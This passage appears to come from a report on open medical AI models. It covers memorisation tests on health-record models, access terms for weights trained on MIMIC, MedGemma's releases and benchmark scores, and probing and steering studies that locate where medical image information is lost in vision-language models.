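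Across 3,000 patients, the continuations matched the real records more closely as the prompt grew from zero to 50 codes. But the closest matches were short records full of routine laboratory tests with normal results, which a model can predict without having memorized any patient's record.

The researchers therefore looked at diagnoses that could do harm if disclosed. For each one, they removed all directly related codes from the prompt, sampled many continuations, and flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of them.

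| Condition | Patients who have it | AUROC, age only | AUROC, 50 codes | Patients flagged, 50 codes | Flagged patients who had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0.548 | 0.742 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0.622 | 0.751 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 0.604 | 0.724 | 202 | 72% |

The model flagged nobody when given only a patient's age. With 50 codes, it was often right about the patients it flagged, but it missed about nine in ten of those with a mental health diagnosis and a larger share of the others. An attacker would also need to already know 50 entries from the victim's medical record.

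A correct guess can come from medical knowledge as well as from memory. For one flagged patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, the model predicted HIV, which Tonekaboni and colleagues accept as sensible reasoning. They were more worried about a 48-year-old with a history of falls. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, and they saw no relevant clue in the prompt. But a doctor might also think of alcohol after repeated falls, so this case is weak evidence of memorisation.

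To test whether the model had memorised one person or learned a general pattern, the team changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again. If the model had memorised one person, a small change should make the prediction disappear. In the two cases the paper presents, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the prediction held for people of similar ages, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern.

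Probes trained on the model's embeddings detected the sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. The team also tested whether the model gave higher probabilities to patients from its training set than to others. Across 10,000 records, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

Prompts that combined an age with a diagnosis found only once in the training data produced two worrying results, one for sedative dependence and one for a mild manic episode. In both cases the diagnosis in the prompt nearly stated the sensitive condition, so the results provide little evidence of memorization.

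The findings are fairly reassuring about EHRMamba2 but much less informative about a medical multimodal model, which may train on whole letters and images. Unlike a list of common codes, a letter has unusual phrases that a model could repeat word for word. The tests also cover only an attacker who can prompt the model and read its outputs. Someone with the weights can use gradients to search for prompts that bring out training data, and that is the risk that matters when a developer decides whether to release the weights.

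### Withholding weights or gating them

Developers have responded to this uncertainty differently. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) does not release any of its models trained on MIMIC, because such models can reproduce patient text. *EarlyDx* shares its fine-tuned weights with approved users through PhysioNet.

Other weights are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, where access conditions vary. To get one health-record model, users must provide a link proving that they have completed the training PhysioNet requires. The terms are looser for Netra-Med-V3-7B, a version of the open model Hulu-Med fine-tuned on medical images and text. Users must confirm that they will do only non-commercial research and won't try to identify patients. They need PhysioNet credentials only if their use "touches MIMIC-CXR-derived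 behaviour", and it's hard to see how a user would know whether it does.

A dataset's owner can also restrict what a trained model may reveal. The agreement for *OpenMHC* (2026), a collection of data from wearable devices, allows researchers to train generative models only if nobody can recreate the data from them. This condition directly addresses the risk that a model will leak its training data, but a developer would struggle to prove compliance because black-box tests can't rule out a leak.

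Privacy therefore affects access in two opposite ways. The rules on sending data make open models, whose internals researchers can also examine, the easiest choice for any experiment on MIMIC. But the risk of memorisation makes developers reluctant to release weights trained on the same records.

The first effect on safety research currently seems stronger. It applies to every MIMIC experiment, and it leaves the strongest closed models less tested on real hospital letters than open ones. The second effect is seriously harmful when a developer withholds the weights, because nobody else can then check the results. It is much less harmful when the weights are available to anyone PhysioNet approves, because researchers who want to test a model on MIMIC need PhysioNet's approval anyway, and the same approval can cover the weights.

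That solution depends on an archive that can vet users, and no such archive exists for the private hospital data behind a model like Med-Gemini. Google, however, said it withheld the model's weights because of concerns about unmonitored use rather than privacy.

Gated access does limit wider use, and a small share of restricted training data can be enough to require it. MIMIC-CXR supplied about 4,400 (8.8%) of Netra-Med's 50,000 training examples. A developer who wants to release a model freely can leave such examples out, but the model would then train on fewer real hospital X-rays. A team could measure how much accuracy these examples add by training the model with and without them, but it would need PhysioNet's approval.

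## MedGemma, released openly in small sizes

Google trained MedGemma, its family of open medical models, partly on 231,483 chest X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR. Unlike some developers that train on MIMIC, Google does not restrict the weights to people PhysioNet has approved. Anyone with a Hugging Face account can download them after accepting Google's terms, and according to the *MedGemma model card*, requests go through immediately.

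A researcher can therefore do many things with MedGemma that outsiders can't do with Med-Gemini. But the MedGemma models are small. The largest has 27 billion parameters, compared with 562 billion for the largest Med-PaLM M.

### Three generations

Google made MedGemma 1 and 1.5 by further training Gemma 3, one of its general-purpose open models, on medical data. It made MedGemma 2 from the newer Gemma 4. The table shows what Google released each time. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. A pretrained checkpoint is saved before instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to answer questions instead of just continuing a text.

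| Model | Released | Inputs | Checkpoints | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1 4B | 2025 | Text, 2D images | Pretrained and instruction-tuned | HAI-DEF |
| MedGemma 1 27B text | 2025 | Text | Instruction-tuned only | HAI-DEF |
| MedGemma 1 27B multimodal | 2025 | Text, 2D images | Instruction-tuned only | HAI-DEF |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 2026 | Text, 2D images, CT and MRI scans, whole tissue slides | Instruction-tuned only | HAI-DEF |
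| MedGemma 2 26B | 3 December 2026 | Text, images, 3D scans, video | Instruction-tuned; no sign of a pretrained one | HAI-DEF and a Prohibited Use Policy |
| MedGemma 2 E4B | 3 December 2026 | The same, plus recorded speech | Instruction-tuned; no sign of a pretrained one | HAI-DEF and a Prohibited Use Policy |

Health AI Developer Foundations (HAI-DEF), Google's collection of open health models, has its own terms of use. Faisal (2026) points out in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* that these terms are stricter than the Apache 2.0 licence that covers Gemma 4 itself.

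MedGemma 1.5 can read CT scans, but its image encoder accepts only two-dimensional images, so software cuts each scan into slices and turns each slice into a colour image. The red channel shows everything from air to bone, the green channel shows soft tissue, and the blue channel shows the narrow range in which fresh bleeding in the brain stands out. The model gets at most 85 slices, or 21,760 image tokens. If a scan has 340 slices, the software keeps about one in four, and a lesion that appears only on the others never reaches the model. Google describes this procedure in *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with suitable scans could measure how often it leaves out a lesion.

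*Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents the newest generation to developers who want to build clinical tools for servers or offline devices. The model can call outside tools. For example, when a question needs a laboratory result, it can write a query to the hospital's record system, read the response and continue. The larger version is a mixture-of-experts model with 25.2 billion parameters. It uses only 3.8 billion for each token because it sends the token to a few of its many small "expert" networks. Toolome's *MedGemma 2*, an entry in a directory of AI tools for biology, reports that each token goes to 8 of 128 experts, plus one that handles every token.

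### MedSigLIP, the image encoder

In 2025 Google also released the image encoder of MedGemma 1 separately, under the name MedSigLIP. Google built it from SigLIP, a general encoder that turns images and captions into vectors, with each image's vector close to that of its caption. Google trained it further on more than 33 million medical images with text, mixed into the original data at a weight of 2% to preserve its performance on ordinary pictures. About 98% of the medical examples were small patches of tissue slides, so the training data included far fewer X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images.

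MedSigLIP can classify an image without a language model. A researcher writes a short description of each possible finding, turns the descriptions into vectors and checks which one is closest to the image's vector. *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren and colleagues, 2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.844 for this method over 13 chest X-ray findings, against 0.824 for an older Google encoder built only for chest X-rays. MedSigLIP was better on fractures (0.708 against 0.637) but slightly worse on pneumonia (0.864 against 0.881).

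A researcher can also train a simple classifier on the vectors. For grading diabetic eye disease, this raised the AUROC from 0.759 to 0.857. The vectors evidently contained more information about the disease than the first method could extract.

Google froze the MedSigLIP encoder when it trained MedGemma 1.5, so the encoder can't explain differences in performance between the two 4B models. On EyePACS, a test of the same eye disease, accuracy rose from 64.9% with the first model to 76.8% with MedGemma 1.5. The gain must have come from the rest of the model or from the new prompts Google wrote for the second test. Anyone with suitable eye images can separate these two effects by running both models with the same prompt.

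MedGemma 2 breaks this continuity because, according to Toolome, it uses Gemma 4's own image encoders instead of MedSigLIP. If an experiment showed that MedSigLIP loses information about small rib fractures, for example, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on MedGemma 2.

### Scores against closed models

When Google tested MedGemma 1.5, it ran the older MedGemma models and Gemini 3 Pro, one of its closed models, on the same tasks.

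| Test (score in %) | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | MedGemma 1 27B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam questions (MedQA) | 64.4 | 69.1 | 85.3 | 95.1 |
| Specialist questions, some with images (MedXpertQA) | 18.8 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 74.4 |
| Skin conditions | 71.8 | 73.5 | 71.7 | 84.0 |
| Chest X-ray findings (CheXpert) | 48.1 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 51.2 |
| Tissue patches | 69.8 | 70.0 | 71.6 | 59.1 |
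| Diabetic eye disease (EyePACS) | 64.9 | 76.8 | 75.3 | 63.4 |
| MRI findings | 51.3 | 64.7 | 57.4 | 55.5 |
| Questions about scans and X-rays (SLAKE) | 72.3 | 59.8 | 70.3 | 62.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, is far ahead of MedGemma 1.5 on medical knowledge and reasoning. Results on images are mixed. MedGemma 1.5 beats the much more expensive Gemini 3 Pro at reading tissue, retinas and MRI scans, but Google took the images for those three tests from the same kinds of sources as MedGemma's training data, though it kept the test cases out of training. On CheXpert, an X-ray set MedGemma never trained on, Gemini 3 Pro is slightly ahead. On ChestX-ray14, another unfamiliar X-ray set, MedGemma 1.5 leads by only 48.4 to 46.9. Some of MedGemma's advantage probably comes from having trained on images from particular hospitals and scanners.

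MedGemma's advantage is also shrinking. In 2025, MedGemma 4B scored 64.9% on EyePACS, compared with 27.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One generation later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 63.4%, though a change of prompts may again explain part of the increase. On tissue patches, Gemini's score rose from 42.7% to 59.1%.

MedGemma 1.5 scored 12.5 points lower than its predecessor on SLAKE. Google calls this a minor regression and objects that the benchmark scores answers by the words they share with a reference answer. The objection is fair, but because both models' weights are available, other researchers can check whether the answers got worse or only changed in wording.

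Published comparisons of MedGemma 2 are mostly with other Gemma models. The small version answers 82.3% of MedQA questions correctly, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026), up from 69.1% for MedGemma 1.5 but still well below Gemini 3 Pro. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) gives Google's results on two more practical tests in *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026). MedAgentBench tests whether the model can look up information in patient records, calculate and place orders over several steps, and MedCalc-Bench Verified has it apply clinical formulas.

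| Test (score in %) | Gemma 4 E4B | MedGemma 2 E4B | Gemma 4 26B | MedGemma 2 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | 48.7 | 53.3 | 81.3 | 86.3 |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified | 37.9 | 59.1 | 66.2 | 72.8 |

Medical training helped the small model most with formulas. On record tasks, it added about five points at either size, but using the larger model made a much bigger difference.

Google also asked a radiologist to compare 306 chest X-ray reports by MedGemma 1 4B with the originals from MIMIC-CXR. The radiologist rated the model's report at least as good in 68% of normal cases and 49% of abnormal ones. Med-Gemini's figures on this dataset were 57% and 43%, so the small open model seems to match the large closed one. However, the comparison relied on one radiologist, who knew which reports came from the model. A hospital with access to MIMIC-CXR could repeat the comparison for MedGemma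 with several blinded radiologists, but could not include Med-Gemini.

### What researchers can do with the weights

MedGemma runs on hardware that many university groups have. The 26B model needs about 58 GB of memory at 16-bit precision, which fits on one large data-centre GPU. It uses only 3.8 billion parameters for each token, but all 25.2 billion must be in memory because the next token may go to different experts. The E4B model needs about 18 GB, or 4 to 5 GB in a compressed build for phones and laptops. So a team can run either version locally on records it can't send to an outside company.

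Clinics may well choose the compressed build of E4B, but Faisal notes that Google has published no accuracy scores for it. Compression rounds the model's weights, which can change its answers. A safety test on the full E4B model is therefore weak evidence about the compressed version a nurse would use on a phone, and researchers should test that version directly.

A team can keep a copy of MedGemma's weights and rerun an experiment on the identical model years later, which is no longer possible with MedLM. The team can also read and change the model's activations. Researchers have done this to find where MedGemma loses information from an image and which internal features correspond to radiology findings.

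Researchers can also fine-tune the model. Google trained MedGemma 4B for one pass over a set of colorectal tissue patches, and its weighted F1 score rose from 32.8 to 94.5. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, raised the 27B text model's score from 86.3% to 93.6% on questions about synthetic patient records. Results for the original model may not hold for a version that a hospital has adapted. By December 2026 other developers had published more than 1,000 models derived from MedGemma, and each needs its own safety tests.

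### What Google did not release

Google lists the datasets behind MedGemma 1 and 1.5 but has not released most of the images. Anyone can download the exam questions, and approved researchers can get MIMIC-CXR. The 32.6 million tissue patches, the CT and MRI scans and most of the skin photographs came from private collections. For MedGemma 1.5, Google added 605,732 private chest X-rays from a hospital group in India. If the model does badly on some group of patients, outsiders can't count how many such patients were in the training data.

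Google also kept the teacher models private. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger one assigns to possible next tokens. MedGemma 1 learned medical text this way from a large teacher, which also generated about 200,000 of the practice questions. MedGemma 1.5 had additional teachers for CT, MRI and tissue slides. A student can pick up its teacher's mistakes, but researchers who find a strange error in MedGemma can't test the teacher on the same question to see whether the error came from there.

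The missing pretrained checkpoints also make it harder to tell which stage of training caused a failure. Suppose a team finds that a note saying the patient has no cough causes MedGemma to miss pneumonia on an X-ray in 45% of cases and Gemma in 30% (these numbers are invented). Medical training may have taught MedGemma to rely on notes more than images, or instruction tuning may have taught it to agree with whatever the user writes. The first problem calls for different medical data and the second for different instruction data.

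With MedGemma 1 4B, the team can find out, because both the medical and the general model exist in pretrained and instruction-tuned form. Let $R$ be the error rate, with $M$ for MedGemma, $G$ for Gemma, $pt$ for pretrained and $it$ for instruction-tuned. Then

$$R_M^{it} - R_G^{it} = \big(R_M^{pt} - R_G^{pt}\big) + \Big[\big(R_M^{it} - R_M^{pt}\big) - \big(R_G^{it} - R_G^{pt}\big)\Big]$$

The first term on the right is the difference that was already there after medical pretraining. The bracket is the extra difference that arose during instruction tuning. If the pretrained models err in 22% and 20% of cases, medical pretraining accounts for 2 of the 15 points and instruction tuning for the other 13. (Pretrained models often don't answer questions properly, so the team would have to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of reading the answers.)

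The team can measure only the 15 points with MedGemma 1.5. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 model card* describes the model as "only available as a 4B multimodal instruction-tuned variant".

Instruction tuning probably lowered one of Google's own results substantially. The pretrained MedGemma 1 4B scored 29.5 for its chest X-ray reports on RadGraph F1, which measures how well a report's clinical content matches the radiologist's. In the later paper, MedGemma 1 4B scored 21.9 on the same images. That score is most likely for the instruction-tuned version, which Google had found to write in Gemma's style rather than that of the hospital's radiologists. Without the pretrained checkpoint, researchers could easily mistake the lower score for a weak ability to interpret X-rays.

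MedGemma 2 may not have a medical pretrained checkpoint. Toolome describes the models as post-trained from Gemma 4, which would mean that Google did the medical training and the instruction tuning in the same stage. The general pretrained model is public, as Google's *gemma-4-26B-A4B* page shows, so a team can measure the combined effect of the medical training and instruction tuning. To separate the two effects, it would need copies of MedGemma 2 saved partway through that stage. It could instead run its own medical training on Gemma 4, but it would then be studying its own model rather than MedGemma 2.

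### Why the models are small

In *MedGemma*, Golden and Pilgrim (2025) gave efficiency and privacy as reasons for offering lightweight models. In the first technical report, Google recommended MedGemma over Gemini for developers who need low costs, local or offline use, full control over adaptation, or a model that doesn't change. MedGemma 4B cost about 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison.

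These are good reasons for a clinic to use MedGemma. Jacaranda Health, which runs a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers, has fine-tuned it for local languages in Tanzania, and nurses approve the advice the model drafts. A leading closed model might give better advice, but it would probably cost more, and the organisation couldn't have adapted it as freely.

Small models also suit Google's business. On its *MedGemma* page for developers, Google suggests using MedGemma to process private data locally before sending anonymised requests to Gemini. A hospital that does this gets MedGemma free but still pays for Gemini.

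How useful MedGemma is for safety research depends on the question. It is the right model to study if a team wants to know whether Jacaranda's service is safe. Findings from it are much less certain to apply to closed models that score nearly three times as high on specialist questions. Researchers also can't check for a trend within the family by comparing the 4B and 27B models, because Google trained them differently.

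Some failures don't appear in a model that is too weak for the task. When Google tested MedGemma 1 in the role of a doctor who questions a simulated patient and orders tests, the 4B version had trouble following the instructions, so checking whether it would order a dangerous test would have been of little use. MedGemma 2 26B completes about six in seven of the MedAgentBench tasks, so researchers can now study the internals of an open medical model while it queries records and places orders. Google has not released a much larger medical model in which researchers could look for the mechanisms they find in the 26B model.

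## Finding where medical image information is lost inside open models

If MedGemma calls a chest X-ray normal when it shows pneumonia, the image encoder may have failed to capture the shadow on the lung, or the language model may have received that information and still produced the wrong answer. Researchers who have the weights can look for the point between the image and the answer where the information is lost.

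In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu and colleagues looked for where image information is lost inside 14 open medical models, three of them from the MedGemma family. They wanted to explain why leading medical multimodal models struggled to match the average of older networks that only classify images. The newer models struggled on three simple classification tasks, despite having far more parameters and training data.

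### How to train a probe

Zhu and colleagues looked for the lost information with probes. To find out whether one layer of a model contains signs of pneumonia, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Collect X-rays with a known diagnosis and set some aside for testing.
2. Run each X-ray through the frozen model and save the vectors that the layer computes for the image, averaged into one.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the diagnosis from the saved vector. Only the classifier's own weights change.
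4. Measure its accuracy on the X-rays set aside.

Zhu and colleagues used a classifier with two layers,

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}\big(W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

where $h$ is the saved vector and training sets the values of $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$. They trained one for every layer of the encoder, the connector and the language model. Then they fine-tuned each model on each dataset and did it all again, which gave 84 curves of accuracy against depth.

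A probe's accuracy means little without something to compare it with. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that probes can recover a good deal of information even from a network with random weights, and that probes with more than one layer are more prone to memorising their training data. These problems matter less when comparing layers of the same model, which is the main use of the 84 curves.

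The three datasets are small by current standards.

| Dataset | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| BUSI (breast ultrasound from a Cairo hospital) | 780 | 133 normal, 437 benign, 210 malignant |
| COVID19-CT (scans copied from preprints) | 746 | 349 with COVID-19, 397 without |
| Chest-Xray (children aged one to five in Guangzhou) | 5,856 | 1,583 normal, 4,273 pneumonia |

The models range from MedVLM-R1, with 2.2 billion parameters, to the larger HuatuoGPT-Vision, with 34.75 billion. The others belong to the Lingshu, ShizhenGPT, Hulu-Med and MedGemma families.

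### The feature health score

To compare so many curves, Zhu and colleagues reduced each one to a feature health score. It rewards a part of the model for ending with high probe accuracy and for improving on its early layers, and penalises it for swings along the way:

$$FHS = P_{end}\,(1 + GF)\,VP$$

$$GF = \ln\frac{P_{end}}{\sqrt{P_{start}\,P_{min}}} \qquad VP = \exp\Big(-0.2\,\frac{\sum_i |P_{i+1} - P_i|}{P_{end}}\Big)$$

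$P_{start}$, $P_{min}$ and $P_{end}$ are the probe accuracies at the first, worst and last layers. Suppose the probes on a four-layer encoder reach 64%, 60%, 80% and 86% (invented numbers). The growth factor $GF$ is $\ln(86/\sqrt{64 \times 60}) = 0.328$. Accuracy changes by 4, 20 and 6 points between layers, or 30 in total, so the volatility penalty $VP$ is $\exp(-0.2 \times 30/86) = 0.933$. The score is $86 \times 1.328 \times 0.933 = 106.5$. If the accuracies were 64%, 84%, 60% and 86%, the changes would add up to 70 points and the score would fall to 97.0.

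The score is useful for comparing one model's encoder with another's, but misleading for comparing an encoder with a connector. A connector that passes everything on unchanged shows no growth, so its score is just its accuracy. On breast ultrasound, MedGemma 1.5's connector lost nothing that the probe could detect, since it scored 88.00 and the probe on the encoder's last layer was only 86.00% accurate. But the encoder's score was 109.54, so comparing the two scores wrongly suggests a loss of a fifth. The paper prints these scores in a row joined by arrows, which encourages readers to make that comparison.

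### Four ways to miss a collapsed lung

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, found that HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B, one of the 14 models, answered "no" to all 432 chest X-rays of patients with pneumothorax, in which air escapes around the lung and makes it collapse. The model often added that the lungs were "well-expanded".

Any of the four failure modes that Zhu and colleagues name could produce that answer. The invented probe accuracies below show how a researcher could tell the modes apart. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

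| Where the fault is | End of encoder | After connector | End of language model | Written answers | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 55 | 55 | 54 | 50 | Train the encoder on labelled X-rays |
| Connector | 88 | 57 | 56 | 50 | Retrain the connector, or let it pass on more tokens |
| Language model | 88 | 87 | 56 | 50 | Train the language model to keep and use image details |
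| Final wording | 88 | 87 | 86 | 50 | Change how the model turns its activations into "yes" or "no" |

Repairing the wrong part of a model would waste effort. For example, if the encoder doesn't capture the thin line at the edge of the lung, retraining the language model can't recover it.

Zhu and colleagues' best evidence concerns faults in the encoder. On the children's X-rays, a probe on the last layer of MedGemma 1.5's encoder reached 69.87%, and the fine-tuned model's written answers reached 70.03%. When the team trained the encoder by itself to classify the images, it reached 85.22%, so the X-rays evidently contained information that the encoder could have extracted. Fine-tuning the encoder as part of the whole model, where it learns only from errors in the text, changed average results by less than half a point in the two models they tried.

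Some of this apparent weakness may be a bias towards one answer. In one setting, the fine-tuned MedGemma 4B had an accuracy of 70.51% on the X-rays and an F1 score of 80.91%. If that F1 score is for pneumonia, 62.5% of the test images were pneumonia cases the model labelled correctly, and only 8% were normal cases it labelled correctly. Since 27% of the dataset is normal, the model probably labelled most healthy chests as pneumonia. A probe trained on the same imbalanced data could develop the same bias.

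The evidence that the connector loses medical image information is weak. Zhu and colleagues list the connector as a failure mode but also report that probe accuracy barely changes there. In general-purpose models, *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) found that 40 to 60% of the ranking of an image's nearest neighbours changed after the connector, and linked the loss of detail to errors on fine-grained questions. The two findings are compatible, because a connector could preserve the difference between a healthy lung and pneumonia while losing detail about a small nodule.

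Language models varied more. Accuracy sometimes dropped sharply at the first layer and then recovered, sometimes stayed flat, and sometimes declined throughout. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to token order. Each token takes in information only from earlier ones, so when the image comes before the question, the model processes the image without any information from the question. Researchers could test this by putting the question first and probing again.

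The written answers rarely had the same accuracy as a probe on the last layer. They were sometimes less accurate and occasionally more accurate.

Kale and Bajwa repeated their test on SIIM-ACR, a dataset in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, and HuatuoGPT-Vision again missed all 432 cases. But a probe on its last layer distinguished X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without one, with an AUROC of 0.746. Lingshu 7B, which its developers fine-tuned from the same general model, found 86.1% of the cases, and its probe reached 0.851. So HuatuoGPT-Vision appears both to hold weaker information about pneumothorax than Lingshu does and to answer "no" despite the information it has.

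A probe could instead be detecting chest drains, which many of the patients in the first dataset already had. Among patients without a visible drain, HuatuoGPT-Vision's AUROC fell to 0.411, which is below chance, though there were only 92 of them. Kale and Bajwa regard SIIM-ACR as the decisive test because the outlines prove that the pneumothorax is still there. But a patient can have both a pneumothorax and a drain, so the outlines don't exclude this explanation. A better argument against it is that removing the direction that represents drains from the activations changed the AUROC by at most 0.067.

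### What a probe recovers and what the model answers

In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) measured the gap between probes and written answers across many models. They used multiple-choice questions, mostly yes-or-no, about pathology images (PathVQA) and radiology images (SLAKE and VQA-RAD). For each model they trained a one-layer probe at every depth, on up to 1,000 questions per dataset, and kept the layer that did best on separate validation questions.

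| Model | Written answers correct (%) | Probe correct (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.1 | 79.5 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.0 | 82.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 66.4 | 80.3 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 73.4 | 84.6 | 11.3 |

In one example, a model described a "lobulated mass with a bluish cartilaginous hue", identified it as a cartilage tumour and wrongly answered yes, while the probe correctly predicted no. The probes also made mistakes that the models avoided. For example, one model recognised lung tissue in a single sentence, but its probe got the question wrong.

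Using token probabilities closes part of the accuracy gap between the models' generated answers and the probes. For three models, Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared the probability of each answer option instead of reading the generated text. Average accuracy rose from 59.8% to 64.4%, while the probes reached 78.6%.

These gaps overstate how much image information the models encode but leave out of their answers, because the probes learned from up to 1,000 correct answers per dataset and the models had none. When the team fine-tuned two models on the full training sets, the probes still scored higher than the written answers, with 84.7% against 79.5% on SLAKE and 70.3% against 59.5% on VQA-RAD. On PathVQA, where the original gaps were largest, the written answers caught up with the probes.

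A probe can also learn patterns in the questions. With a black rectangle in place of every image, a probe on Llama 3.2 11B still reached 68.4% accuracy on VQA-RAD, about the same as the 68.1% the model scored in its written answers with the real images. The probe reached 76.0% with the real images, so only about 8 points of its accuracy depended on them. On SLAKE, the images added 15 points. The paper doesn't report this control for PathVQA.

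### Does the model use what a probe finds?

The standard objection to probing is that a model may contain information that does not affect its answers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with models trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the models only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still distinguish past from present tense with about 80% accuracy, almost as well as in models trained on both. Much of the information came from the word vectors the models started with.

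Nourbakhsh and colleagues accept the objection, describing MedProb as a test of what the activations contain and saying that high accuracy doesn't show that this information causes the model's answers. Kale and Bajwa concede the same point, but they also have some evidence from the answers. They ranked the X-rays by how strongly HuatuoGPT-Vision favoured "yes" over "no". Although the model always favoured "no", X-rays with a pneumothorax tended to rank higher, with an AUROC of 0.641. So something related to pneumothorax, or to the drains that often accompany it, influences the answer.

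Zhu and colleagues offer a partial reply by probing the last token of the prompt as well as the image tokens. The model chooses its first word from the last token's vector, so information there is at least available for that choice. In the two Lingshu models they plotted, probes on the last token initially performed worse than probes on the image tokens but caught up in the middle and later layers.

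Only an intervention can show that the model uses the information. In a small vision model trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) took the activation for one object in a two-object image and copied it into a run on a one-object image. The model's count changed from one to two, which shows that the copied activation affected the answer.

Interventions have been much less successful at correcting medical errors. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 written patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, which recognised 45% of the dangerous ones. A probe separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They then shifted the model's activations towards those typical of the dangerous cases it had caught. At the strongest setting, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it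 had originally caught. Changing features found by a sparse autoencoder corrected none.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found a similar result with medical exam questions. A probe could partly recognise errors on questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly, but 29 ways of shifting the activations failed to fix them. Deleting the information the probe used lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions did not lower it, so the model seems to depend on this information.

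These two experiments used only text, but they suggest that the "final wording" fault may be harder to repair than it looks. Developers could instead run a probe alongside the model to flag likely mistakes. Liu's probe for correct answers could catch some, but with an AUROC of 0.610 on new questions, it would miss many.

### Larger models in the same family

Zhu and colleagues tested at least two model sizes in each of five families. The table gives the accuracy of the written answers after fine-tuning, from the smallest model to the largest.

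| Family | Breast ultrasound (%) | COVID-19 CT (%) | Chest X-ray (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B → 34B | 84.0 → 86.0 | 78.8 → 80.3 | 78.5 → 73.6 |
| Lingshu 7B → 32B | 85.3 → 85.3 | 81.3 → 80.8 | 73.6 → 76.1 |
| ShizhenGPT 7B → 32B | 86.0 → 89.3 | 81.3 → 83.7 | 73.7 → 76.6 |
| Hulu-Med 4B → 32B | 83.3 → 90.7 | 75.9 → 78.3 | 77.4 → 83.5 |
| MedGemma 4B → 27B | 84.0 → 86.7 | 80.8 → 85.2 | 70.5 → 72.0 |

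The largest model did better in 12 of 15 comparisons, usually by a few points. Some of these gains are tiny. The ultrasound scores are multiples of two-thirds of a point, which implies a test set of 150 images, so MedGemma's gain there is only four more correct answers. The two HuatuoGPT-Vision models differ in encoder and language model as well as size.

The health score for the language model fell in 12 of the same 15 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues take the mixed scores as evidence that larger models don't automatically fix the four faults. That may be true, but the formula probably exaggerates the problem. It adds up the changes between all layers, so a model with more layers gets a larger penalty even if the changes between its layers are no bigger.

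In *MedProb*, Gemma 27B beat Gemma 4B by 12 points in written answers but by only 2.5 points when Nourbakhsh and colleagues used probes. The larger model's main advantage may therefore be in using the information it holds to produce an answer. However, increasing a model's size doesn't reliably fix its failure to detect a specific condition. In Kale and Bajwa's first dataset, MedGemma found 37.7% of the pneumothoraces at 4B and 56.5% at 27B, while Qwen2.5-VL, the general model behind HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B, found none at 7B and 4.4% at 72B.

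### What a text API leaves out

Kale and Bajwa could have found the missed pneumothoraces through a text API. They could also have run their test of whether answers depend on the image, which replaced each X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. An API that also returned token probabilities would have let them measure how strongly the model favoured "no", and let Nourbakhsh and colleagues compare the answer options.

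The probes, the attempts to correct errors by changing activations, and the experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained the encoder by itself would all have been impossible. Embeddings from the encoder would be enough to check for the first fault in the table, but not to follow the information any further.

Suppose a closed model missed every pneumothorax. Outsiders could prove it and warn hospitals, which is the most urgent thing to do. But they couldn't tell whether the developer needed to train a better encoder or change how the model words its answers. If the developer announced a fix, outsiders could check whether the model now found the pneumothoraces in their test set, but they would have to rely on the developer's account of what had been wrong.

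## Features found inside radiology models

A probe can only detect what researchers train it to detect. Kale and Bajwa could check whether HuatuoGPT-Vision was detecting chest drains instead of collapsed lungs because they had thought of drains and could label them. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into thousands of features without needing labels, and researchers then try to work out what each feature represents.

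Researchers have used the method to find recognisable clinical features in several small radiology models. But strengthening or weakening those features rarely changes only what the researchers intended.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

MedGemma 4B represents each token with 2,560 numbers. It probably handles far more than 2,560 concepts, so no single number is likely to mean "fluid around the lung". A sparse autoencoder rewrites the whole vector as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the version Google trained for its Gemma 3 models. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into features $f$, and a decoder turns the features back into an approximation of $x$:

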